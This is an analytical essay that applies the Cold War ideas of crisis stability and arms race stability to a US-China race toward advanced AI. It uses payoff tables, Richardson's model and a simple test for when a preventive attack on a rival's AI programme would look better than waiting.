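# Crisis Stability and Arms Race Stability in an AI Takeoff

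## What do crisis stability and arms race stability mean?

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even in a tense confrontation. Arms race stability means that neither side gains by expanding or accelerating its programme in response to the other. Together they make up strategic stability in its narrow sense. American nuclear strategists developed both ideas in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each building forces that could destroy the other within hours. Analysts have since applied the terms to newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, where the main rivals are the United States and China.

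Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across most of them. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it can be fast or slow, smooth or jerky. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems that improve AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. A government that expects a rival to gain such a lead has a reason to race, which is a problem of arms race stability, and possibly a reason to attack, which is a problem of crisis stability.

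### Where the ideas came from

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American defence research institute RAND Corporation, argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that remain after an enemy has attacked them. Most Western commentators in the late 1950s believed that hydrogen bombs had made general war nearly obsolete simply because both sides had them, which Wohlstetter thought was complacent. One journalist had claimed that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that, even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb's crater, the chance of any of them surviving would be about one in a million. The real American bombers spent about four per cent of their time in the air and the rest on bases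 that Soviet planners could find.

Survival was one of six requirements on his list. A retaliating force also had to operate affordably in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A force that meets all six can inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike, an ability strategists came to call a secure second strike.

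Thomas Schelling, an economist who also wrote for RAND, studied how vulnerability affects two sides that both prefer peace. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players' expectations of each other could lead them into war. The paper became a chapter of his best-known book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But thinking that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, can lead either of them to shoot first.

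In the next chapter Schelling concluded that an inaccurate missile on an undetectable submarine is better for both sides than an accurate missile on an exposed launch pad, which still sounds perverse. The submarine's missile can destroy a city but not the other side's forces, so its owner has no reason to fire first and its target has no reason to panic. The exposed missile is useful mainly to whoever shoots first. Schelling even suggested that Americans should hope for the Soviet Union to have invulnerable submarines too. By August 1961 the argument was familiar enough for the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool to treat it as a common assumption. In *On Escalation and Deterrence*, Pool (1961) described vulnerable first-strike weapons as the "villains of the piece" in current writing.

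Schelling and Morton Halperin turned this into a programme in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They started from the premise that existing military technology itself did much to determine the likelihood of war, so enemies had something to cooperate on. The book reached members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. Its reasoning later helped to justify the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. A later US-Russian statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, called the treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability".

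The clearest official wording dates from 1 June 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement on future arms talks (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They promised to seek agreements that would remove incentives for a nuclear first strike by putting fewer warheads on each missile and giving priority to weapons that could survive an attack. They also agreed to tell each other every January how they planned to change the size of their arsenals, which addresses arms race stability more than crisis stability. A companion statement on the START treaty, held by the same library, described the treaty's reductions as designed "to make a first strike less plausible".

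### Definitions, and two reasons to attack

Officials and scholars have used "strategic stability" to mean anything from the absence of a first-strike incentive to general international harmony. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, proposed a strict definition. A crisis is stable if fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither side a reason, real or perceived, to launch its own nuclear weapons first. Arms race stability means that neither side has or perceives an incentive to improve or enlarge its nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain from striking first in a future crisis. Perceived incentives matter because governments act on mistaken fears as well as justified ones.

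Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, regards crisis stability and arms race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes. It can raise its alert level within hours or days, as China's defence minister Lin Biao did on 18 October 1969, fearing a Soviet attack. It can move existing weapons over months, and Acton thinks this kind of fear partly explains why Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. Over years, it can build more weapons.

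Other definitions are broader. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a paper from the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies, counts a crisis as stable only if the parties have no incentive to preempt or to escalate. Including escalation covers much that Acton leaves out, such as a losing army using a nuclear weapon to stop a conventional defeat.

Acton's strict definition also leaves out preventive attacks, since it covers only preemptive ones. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively when it wants to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. The usual examples are Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 for preemption and its bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 for prevention. Reassurance about a rival's current intentions can remove a preemptive motive but does little about a preventive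 one, since the attacker may already believe that the rival means no harm this year. The broader definition, in which neither side gains by attacking first, covers both kinds of attack. It is necessary for the AI case because much of the worry there is about what a rival will be able to do later.

### A strike game

A simple game shows how fear and vulnerability combine. States A and B each choose to wait or strike. The table shows A's payoffs in arbitrary units, and B's payoffs are symmetric.

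| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −50 |
| A strikes | −20 | −35 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, since A would lose 20 by striking and nothing by waiting. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will strike. Waiting has an expected payoff of −50*p*. Striking has an expected payoff of −20(1 − *p*) − 35*p*, or −20 − 15*p*. Striking is better when 35*p* exceeds 20, that is, when *p* is above about 57%.

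Schelling's general rule gives the same figure. The loss from attacking in error (20) divided by the loss from waiting in error (50 − 35, or 15) equals the odds of a rival attack at which a player should switch from waiting to striking. In this example, the odds are 4 to 3.

Suppose A now puts its weapons in submarines. It loses 30 instead of 50 if B attacks while A waits, and 25 instead of 35 if both strike. A still loses 20 by attacking in error, but mistakenly waiting now adds only 5 to its losses. The odds become 4 to 1, and the threshold rises to 80%. A's goals haven't changed, but it can wait more safely to see whether the alarm is real. If B's forces also become survivable, B's retaliation raises A's loss from a lone strike to 25, and the threshold rises to 83%.

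In Schelling's model, fear of attack doesn't change either side's choice until the chance of attack passes a threshold, which his payoffs put at 50%. This contradicted his initial intuition that small fears would feed on each other and grow. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking through accident or irrationality, both still choose to wait, and the risk of attack from each stays at 20%. If one side's chance rises to 80%, both attack for certain, because the calmer state must strike in self-defence and the other, knowing this, must strike too. A state can therefore benefit from paying for its enemy's warning system, because an enemy it cannot surprise has less reason to fear it.

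Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the threshold to evaluate weapons. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called it the "critical risk" and recommended policies that raised it on both sides. His example was a proposal to place exposed, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The missiles would lower the critical risk for both governments, even though they seemed to add to deterrence, because few would survive a Soviet attack while all of them would strengthen an American one. Ellsberg's table is simpler than the one above because it gives striking a single payoff whatever the other side does. With the first set of numbers, it would put the threshold at 40% instead of 57%. The payoffs are guesses, so the arithmetic supports the direction in which the threshold moves but not the exact percentages.

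In the same game, prevention differs because it lowers A's payoff when both sides wait. If A expects continued peace to leave it facing a much stronger rival, that payoff falls below 0. At −15, the original threshold drops from 57% to 25%. Below −20, A does better to strike even when it is certain that B will not.

### A model of the build-up

The standard model of an arms race is older than the bomb. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, worked it out between the world wars. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' stocks of arms, then

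d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much cost restrains each side's buildup. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a state arm even if it were not reacting to the other side. The stocks of arms settle at a fixed level if *kl* is smaller than *ab*, and otherwise grow without limit.

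In a simplified version, A adds 100 missiles and each side answers the other's latest increase with half as many. B adds 50, A adds 25, B adds 12 or 13, and the additions shrink toward zero as the combined total approaches 200. If each side instead answers with 1.2 times as many, the additions run 100, 120, 144, 173, 207, and the tenth answer alone is 619. The build-up ends if the product of the two reaction rates is below 1. Restraint on one side can therefore be enough, since rates of 1.2 for A and 0.5 for B give a product of 0.6. Schelling found that the same condition applies to warning systems when each side makes its alarms more sensitive in response to the other's. The process settles only if the product of the two responses is below 1.

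The converging case is still, strictly speaking, a race that eventually stops, since each side sees a reason to respond to the other. The model is also mechanical, in that Richardson's equations don't explain why a government reacts at 0.5 or at 1.2. A large *g* can produce an enormous arsenal even when the sides hardly react to each other.

### Weapons that affect both kinds of stability

Missile defence is the classic example of a weapon that can harm both crisis stability and arms race stability. A system that can stop 20 missiles is almost useless against an attack by 1,000, but it becomes valuable if its owner strikes first and destroys 980 of them, leaving 20 to intercept. Even a thin defence can therefore make a first strike more attractive, which gives the rival a reason to build more missiles. This was the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty. The effect depends, however, on what the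 defence protects. Schelling pointed out that a shield over Chicago with an even chance of success would be a poor prospect, while a shield that saved a large part of the retaliatory force would greatly strengthen deterrence.

Missiles with several warheads (MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) reduce the number of missiles an attacker needs. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys only half of the other force. With three warheads per missile, 67 missiles can destroy all 100, leaving the attacker 33 in reserve. Both sides are then better off shooting first, although neither has built more missiles. MIRVs are also a cheap way to overwhelm a missile defence, so a defence on one side encourages the other to add warheads, which then threaten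 the first side's silos. The 1990 promise to put fewer warheads on each missile was meant to address this.

A build-up can also make a crisis more stable. Every state with nuclear weapons has mobile missiles on roads, missile submarines or both, as Acton notes, and most of these programmes presumably began at least partly because moving weapons are hard to destroy. Adding them to an arsenal makes it safer to wait. Simply having more missiles can help too. Schelling imagined a defender who needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one. If the defender starts with 200, the attacker needs a little over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If the defender starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and against 800 it needs more than 2,400. Because the number the attacker needs grows faster than the defender's arsenal, two states with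 large forces can tolerate cheating or a temporary lag that would alarm two states with small ones. The calculation assumes single-warhead missiles fired all at once, and Schelling called it too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races.

Despite their calming effect, mobile missiles also create risks. A government that moves them out of their garages during a crisis makes them safer from attack, but it may look as if it is preparing to fire, and it raises the chance of an accident or an unauthorised launch. In an arms race, deploying mobile missiles can provoke a rival as much as deploying any other kind. The Soviet SS-20, deployed against Western Europe in the 1970s, was mobile and hard to destroy, so it met criteria that American negotiators had put forward. NATO answered with new missiles of its own, and the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War followed.

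### Is the concept worth keeping?

The SS-20 story comes from *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026), a *Texas National Security Review* essay by a historian who doubts that stability was ever a single agreed goal. His best evidence is that Schelling wrote about how to make first use of nuclear weapons unattractive and also about how to exploit the fear of it. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memorandum recommending that nuclear weapons, if it came to using them, be used to frighten the Soviet leadership and not to destroy particular targets. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official of the period, later called this "a mug's game" because if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, until somebody decided to strike first with everything.

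Gavin does not put this down to confusion. The United States had promised to defend West Germany against a larger Soviet army, partly so that West Germany would not build its own bomb. To make the promise believable, Washington had to look willing to use nuclear weapons first, and complete mutual vulnerability would have undercut that. After the treaties of 1972 it spent heavily on accurate missiles suited to attacking Soviet forces. Gavin also objects to the history behind the theory. Schelling's generation read July 1914 as a war that mobilisation schedules had caused, whereas most historians now see deliberate political choices. (Whether arms races cause wars is a separate and much-disputed question.)

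In *The Strategic Stability Dialogue* (2021), Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, and Michaela Dodge raise a different objection, that the theory assumes an opponent who thinks like an American. If Moscow regards limited nuclear use as a tool for gaining territory, a weapon's technical features do not determine whether it is stabilising, because a missile that one state uses to protect the existing order may help another to overturn it. They also reject the idea that American programmes drove the arms race while the Soviet Union merely reacted, and they think some missile defence is prudent against North Korea or Iran.

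The Soviet record gives them some support. Moscow kept building up its forces through the 1970s, when it already had a secure second strike. In Richardson's terms this looks like a large *g*, and a theory that explains every build-up as a reaction to a rival cannot account for it. Acton accepts this but denies that it refutes the concept. He argues that a secure second strike was necessary for the Soviet build-up to end, but that nobody should have expected it to be sufficient. He prefers to test the concept by whether states that fear for their forces start to build, as the Soviet Union did after the Berlin and Cuban crises exposed its vulnerability.

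He also has a good answer on crises. If Soviet leaders planned to fight a nuclear war and assumed that Americans planned the same, it was even more important that they not expect an American first strike, because aggressive aims add to the fear of attack.

Acton's main reply is that a narrow definition is more useful because different dangers need different remedies. Survivable forces, reliable warning and good communication between capitals address the fear of a first strike. If a weak state might use nuclear weapons to escape a conventional defeat, the remedy is different, perhaps a better balance of conventional forces. Using "stability" for both problems hides this difference. It also hides cases in which a government knowingly accepts a higher risk of preemption to make its threats more credible. The Berlin memorandum is such a case, and the narrow definition makes it possible to specify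 the risk the government would have accepted.

The definition is useful for sorting policies by their effect on the fear of attack, but not for showing that governments will choose the policies that reduce it. It is also uncertain whether both rivals will accept this definition. Much of the Chinese literature that Acton cites treats balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability, and concludes that the classic concept does not apply directly to a relationship in which the United States is much stronger.

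## What would count as a first strike or a build-up in AI development?

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attempt to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be launched. In an AI race, the phrase could refer to three acts. A state might attack its rival's AI programme. It might use its own advanced AI to disarm the rival, so that the rival could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons. Or it might use its own nuclear weapons early because it fears it is about to be disarmed. A build-up is also harder to define for AI than it was for missiles, because much of it looks like ordinary business investment.

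### Three kinds of strike

An attack on an AI programme could target laboratories, chip plants, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and people from researchers to investors. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists these targets in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The means range from missile strikes and cyberattacks to sabotage, assassination and threats. Mueller excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition, so a ban on selling chips to a rival is not a strike, even if it slows the rival more than a cyberattack would. Stealing a copy of a model isn't one either, since the owner still has the original.

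Most attacks of this kind would be preventive, because a half-trained model poses no immediate threat and the attacker would be worried about what it will become. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter, uses the term "preemptive war" for military action to stop a state from achieving or deploying a dangerous AI capability, but most of what he describes is prevention as defined earlier. The difference can matter in law because, as Mueller notes, preemptive war may be legal and preventive war usually is not.

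The fear of a disarming strike dates from the Cold War, but the attacker would now use AI to find submarines and mobile launchers, break into the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down any surviving missiles. Strategists call a completely successful strike of this kind a "splendid first strike". Nikita Lalwani, who thinks AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that such a strike would require pinpointing every nuclear weapon the adversary has.

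Early nuclear use would probably come from the weaker side. It fits Acton's strict definition of crisis instability, since the motive is fear that the other side is about to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that worries about a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also think weaker states might be drawn to automated launch decisions as they fall further behind, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. One kind of strike could also set off another, because a state whose data centres failed during a crisis might conclude that an attempt to disarm it had begun.

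### What a build-up consists of

Hardware is the most visible part of an AI build-up. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. They propose two measures that would be more informative than a count of chips. "National Inference Compute" is the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. A country with enormous capacity spread across many companies might have a high rate of output but be slow to redirect it, and so be less ready for a crisis than its totals suggest.

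Talent matters too, and a programme can also pull ahead without new hardware or staff by moving faster. An AI developer can gain weeks by skipping safety tests, whereas skipping tests doesn't add to a missile force. Brundage observed in 2025 that external testers were getting between a few days and a few weeks with new models, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change, but points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. In Richardson's terms, these provisions are reactions to a rival, written down in advance.

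Military adoption is the other component of a build-up. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they integrate it. Two states with equally good models could therefore still race to put them into weapons, planning and intelligence work. Brundage expects competition to make it intolerable for either side to be much more cautious than the other.

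Arms race stability concerns expansion in response to a rival, which excludes much of the growth in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly defines a state as racing if its decisions about advanced AI are driven primarily by the goal of reaching AGI before others do. A company that buys chips because customers will pay for the output is not racing in this sense. Its purchases belong in Richardson's *g*, the growth that would occur without any rival. Outsiders will struggle to tell the difference, because the same data centre can serve both purposes. A government may therefore mistake commercial growth for racing and start racing in response.

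### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024. The Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that companies' timelines and incentives can differ from those of their governments, which makes signalling harder. A president might therefore promise restraint and be unable to deliver it, or a rival government might mistake a product launch for state policy. The problem may be smaller in China, whose AI sector Mueller describes as more centrally controlled.

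Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that nuclear technology is a narrow field whose infrastructure outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Expanding a commercial cloud service therefore increases a country's military potential, whether or not anyone intends it. An attack on a data centre would also disrupt the businesses and public services that depend on it, so even a limited strike could look like an attack on the whole economy.

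Software can be copied, so an AI model, unlike a missile, may survive a strike on the site that holds it if there is a backup elsewhere. The backup still needs chips to run, and Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that steal frontier models. Destroying hardware could therefore gain the attacker time, while deleting one copy of the software might gain almost none. Copying also reduces the reward for a build-up, because a rival that steals the finished model gets much of the benefit while spending far less.

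Unlike the nuclear arms race, which had no obvious end, an AI race may have a perceived finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because a race needs a defined goal. They take the goal of an AI race to be a decisive advantage in its most extreme form, enough superiority for complete world domination. If AI can't provide that advantage, the losers may catch up in time, and losing is much less frightening. Schelling's calculation suggested that two states with large missile forces could tolerate a temporary lag. But if an AI race has a finish line, a state that falls a few months behind might never catch up, and governments that believe in the finish line will treat every month as important.

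The most important difference is that an AI programme has no obvious equivalent of a retaliatory force. A missile that survives an attack can punish the attacker, while a surviving data centre can only go on running models. Retaliating against the attacker's own AI industry might not deter it either. Mueller compares the exchange to chess, where a state that is losing the race might gladly give up a rook to take a queen. He thinks a deterrent would probably have to threaten harm beyond the AI sector, but threats of that kind are hard to believe when the attack is small or anonymous. (Threats of sabotage are the basis of one proposed answer, mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.)

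The comparison is more reassuring in one respect, because the owner of an exposed missile may have to fire it or lose it, while the owner of an exposed data centre has no such reason to attack within minutes. The data centre's vulnerability mainly tempts the rival, and the pressure to strike builds over months or years.

### Could an AI lead cancel nuclear retaliation?

If an AI programme can't be used to retaliate, the United States and China must rely on other forces, and ultimately on nuclear weapons, to prevent conquest or coercion by a rival with better AI. Much of the fear of losing the race comes from the idea that an AI lead could remove this protection.

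In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat it as a serious possibility that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They describe a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI systems that locate mobile launchers, and greatly improved missile defence. Such breakthroughs could give the leading state what they call a "strategic monopoly". On a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that a good anti-missile system would do away with mutual assured destruction and be "totally destabilizing". The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, rested on much the same reasoning.

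In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He imagined the military technology of the whole twentieth century arriving in under a decade. Rendall and colleagues list him among the writers who think AI might find submarines and mobile launchers or produce a leak-proof missile defence.

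Aschenbrenner's historical examples don't support the nuclear part of his claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War isn't evidence of what technical superiority achieves against a nuclear-armed state. He also mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%. Letting only three missiles through is an excellent result against conventional warheads, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

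James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, gives the most detailed reply, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Following Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a minuscule economy and a population 7% the size of the United States' and 2% the size of China's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Faster economic growth or better drones would not change this, so a state that led in AI would need a way to disarm its rival or to stop nearly every weapon the rival launched.

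Fearon's first argument against a disarming strike is that it would be complex. The attacker has to destroy several submarines at the same moment, along with road-mobile missiles, bombers that may be hidden or airborne, and buried stores of weapons. Even if AI interprets the sensor data very well, thousands of pieces of hardware and many people must all perform as planned.

Suppose the defender has 200 separately hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%, and on average two survive. If the attacker's chance against each weapon rises to 99.9%, the chance of complete success is still 82%. Complete success could be far more likely if the outcomes were not independent, for example if a single discovery exposed every submarine or one intrusion blocked every launch order.

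A disarming strike is also impossible to test, because it would happen only once, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The operators of an air traffic system, by contrast, can learn from its faults because it runs every day. AI could run better simulations of a strike, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether the results were more accurate or highly misleading. A government might therefore have a good chance of success without having a sound reason to believe it does.

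An attacker has to combine readings from many kinds of instruments to locate the weapons, a task known as sensor fusion. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist argued from theoretical computer science that AI will be unable to solve the sensor fusion problems involved in a splendid first strike. As Fearon reports the argument, the information is too incomplete and the problem too complex for any physically possible computer, perhaps even a quantum one. The defender can also make the problem arbitrarily harder by adding decoys and other deceptions. Proofs of this kind often concern exact answers or the hardest cases, so an attacker might still get a useful approximation. But an approximation is likely to miss some weapons, and a splendid first strike has to destroy them all.

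An attacker who used a cyberattack to disable the networks that carry launch orders would not need to find the weapons. Receiving the order to fire is the one of Wohlstetter's six requirements for a retaliating force where a single failure could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that the disruption would be temporary unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. States can also separate nuclear systems from outside networks (air-gapping), as they already do to a significant degree. Where radio is unavoidable, they can combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.

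He is less confident here. He writes that he would be surprised if engineers couldn't make these links impenetrable, which is a reasonable guess, but he hasn't shown it. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or extort the people who run the system, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor worry.

Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can change course unpredictably. If a physical device sets the course at random, greater intelligence doesn't help the defender predict it. Decoys again multiply the number of objects to track.

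A threatened state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small devices into the attacker's country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

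Rendall and colleagues object that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon answers that if superintelligence may have any power that physics allows, nobody can plan against it, and racing to acquire it would make little sense because no government could be trusted with it. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it includes no method for finding the submarines, and Fearon has plausible countermeasures to the specific methods proposed so far.

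Timing is a bigger problem for Fearon. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had its first deployment. Countermeasures might be possible but arrive too late. However, the AI leader also has to build and install its sensors across an ocean, and Fearon stresses how long armed forces take to turn ideas into working equipment. The sensor technology is also uncertain. Pruet and colleagues say that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that could make magnetic detection of submarines more practical, but that no breakthrough has been confirmed.

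On the evidence so far, an AI lead is unlikely to make a state confident that it could disarm a rival whose forces are numerous, dispersed and well hidden. This conclusion is weaker if the rival has few weapons or conceals them poorly.

### The danger of partial gains

AI could damage both kinds of stability without eliminating the threat of nuclear retaliation. Fearon concedes that AI might improve an attacker's odds in a first strike against existing forces by reducing the damage to expect in return. He still thinks a premeditated attack would be unlikely, since few political aims would be worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis or the opening of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike.

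The strike game from the previous section shows why. Suppose AI lets A destroy more of B's forces, so that A loses only 10 from a lone strike instead of 20. A still prefers to wait if it is sure that B will, but it now strikes once it puts the chance of B attacking above 40%, down from about 57%. B also has more to lose from being attacked first. If its loss from waiting while A strikes rises from 50 to 60, its threshold falls from about 57% to about 44%. An improvement in A's technology alone therefore makes both sides more willing to attack.

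Partial gains would also give B a reason to build. Fearon expects a threatened state to add more weapons or different ones to restore its ability to retaliate, and he warns that some of these measures would be dangerous. More decoys and better-hidden submarines would make it safer for B to wait. Smuggled warheads, or missiles that need no contact after launch, might also preserve B's ability to retaliate, but they would leave leaders with less control over their weapons during a crisis.

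## When would a rival's AI progress make an attack look better than waiting?

Even a small war between the United States and China would destroy things that both want to keep. The two governments could in principle agree beforehand to whatever outcome the fighting would produce and avoid the damage. Political scientists call this the inefficiency puzzle of war, and it applies to a raid on a data centre as much as to an invasion. A government that attacks must therefore think that attacking is better than any bargain on offer.

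*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fight. One is private information, which each side has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russia would have dismissed a boast and a real explanation would have given away the plan. A government with an unusually capable AI model in a secret laboratory would have much the same problem.

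The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides agree about who is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem.

### Why a promise of restraint may not help

A rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to accept the guarantee. But both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. The declining state may therefore fight while it still can.

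For example, suppose a disputed territory is worth 100 this decade and 100 the next. If the states fight now, the winner gets the value from both decades, minus the fifth that the fighting destroys, which leaves 160. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now, so war is worth 112 to it. By next decade its chance will fall to 10%, and the rising state will have to concede only 8 to keep it from fighting. Even if the rising state concedes all 100 this decade, the declining state gets only 108 from peace, so it does better to fight now.

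Peace would have given the two states 200 to share. A split of 130 to 70 would leave both better off than war, but the rising state would have to give up 30 next decade, and nobody can make it give up more than 8. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 40%, it could still extract 32 next decade, so a peaceful deal would work. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) identified large, rapid shifts in power as the common cause of such breakdowns. A gradual decline is less dangerous because the rising state can compensate its rival along the way.

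Economic growth seldom produces shifts of that size and speed. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". People fear that an intelligence explosion would produce one.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how far other states could trust an American promise, in that case, not to use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that any penalty for breaking the promise has to outweigh the gain from breaking it, and a financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. Another is that intentions change, because new people take office and those who stay may want different things once domination is within reach. China's leaders could therefore believe the current American president and still doubt a later one.

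### A test for attacking

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI programme can compare four quantities. Let *p* be the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Waiting carries an expected loss of *pL*. Attacking reduces that loss to *p*(1 − *s*)*L* but adds *C*. An attack therefore pays if

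*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

The table sets *L* at 100 and compares a cheap attack with an expensive one.

| Rival's progress | *p* | *s* | *p* × *s* × *L* | Attack if *C* = 20? | Attack if *C* = 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | No | No |
| Fast takeoff, seen early | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Fast takeoff, seen late | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | No | No |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In the slow takeoff, the rival probably won't get far enough ahead to justify an attack. If the government notices a fast takeoff late, it is just as frightened as if it had noticed early, but an attack would stop little because the rival may already have a finished model and copies of it at many sites.

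A cost of 60 represents an attack on a nuclear power. In that case, a government that put *p* at 0.8 would attack only if it thought the attack had more than a 75% chance of working. If it put that chance at 50%, it would hold back even if it were certain that the rival would otherwise win.

But *C* depends on the chance that the attack escalates to nuclear war. Suppose the attack does the attacker 10 units of harm whatever happens, and a nuclear war would do 500, five times as much as losing the race. *C* is then 60 if leaders put the chance of escalation at 10%, and 20 if they put it at 2%. In the fast takeoff seen early, attacking looks better than waiting whenever they put it below 6%. No intelligence agency could reliably tell a president whether the risk was 2% or 10%, so the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons depends partly on leaders' guesses about the risk.

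Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND developed a similar framework without the arithmetic in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked which variables push states towards preventive war and applied them to AGI in three scenarios. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, quotes their four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. Three correspond roughly to the terms above: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack and its cost.

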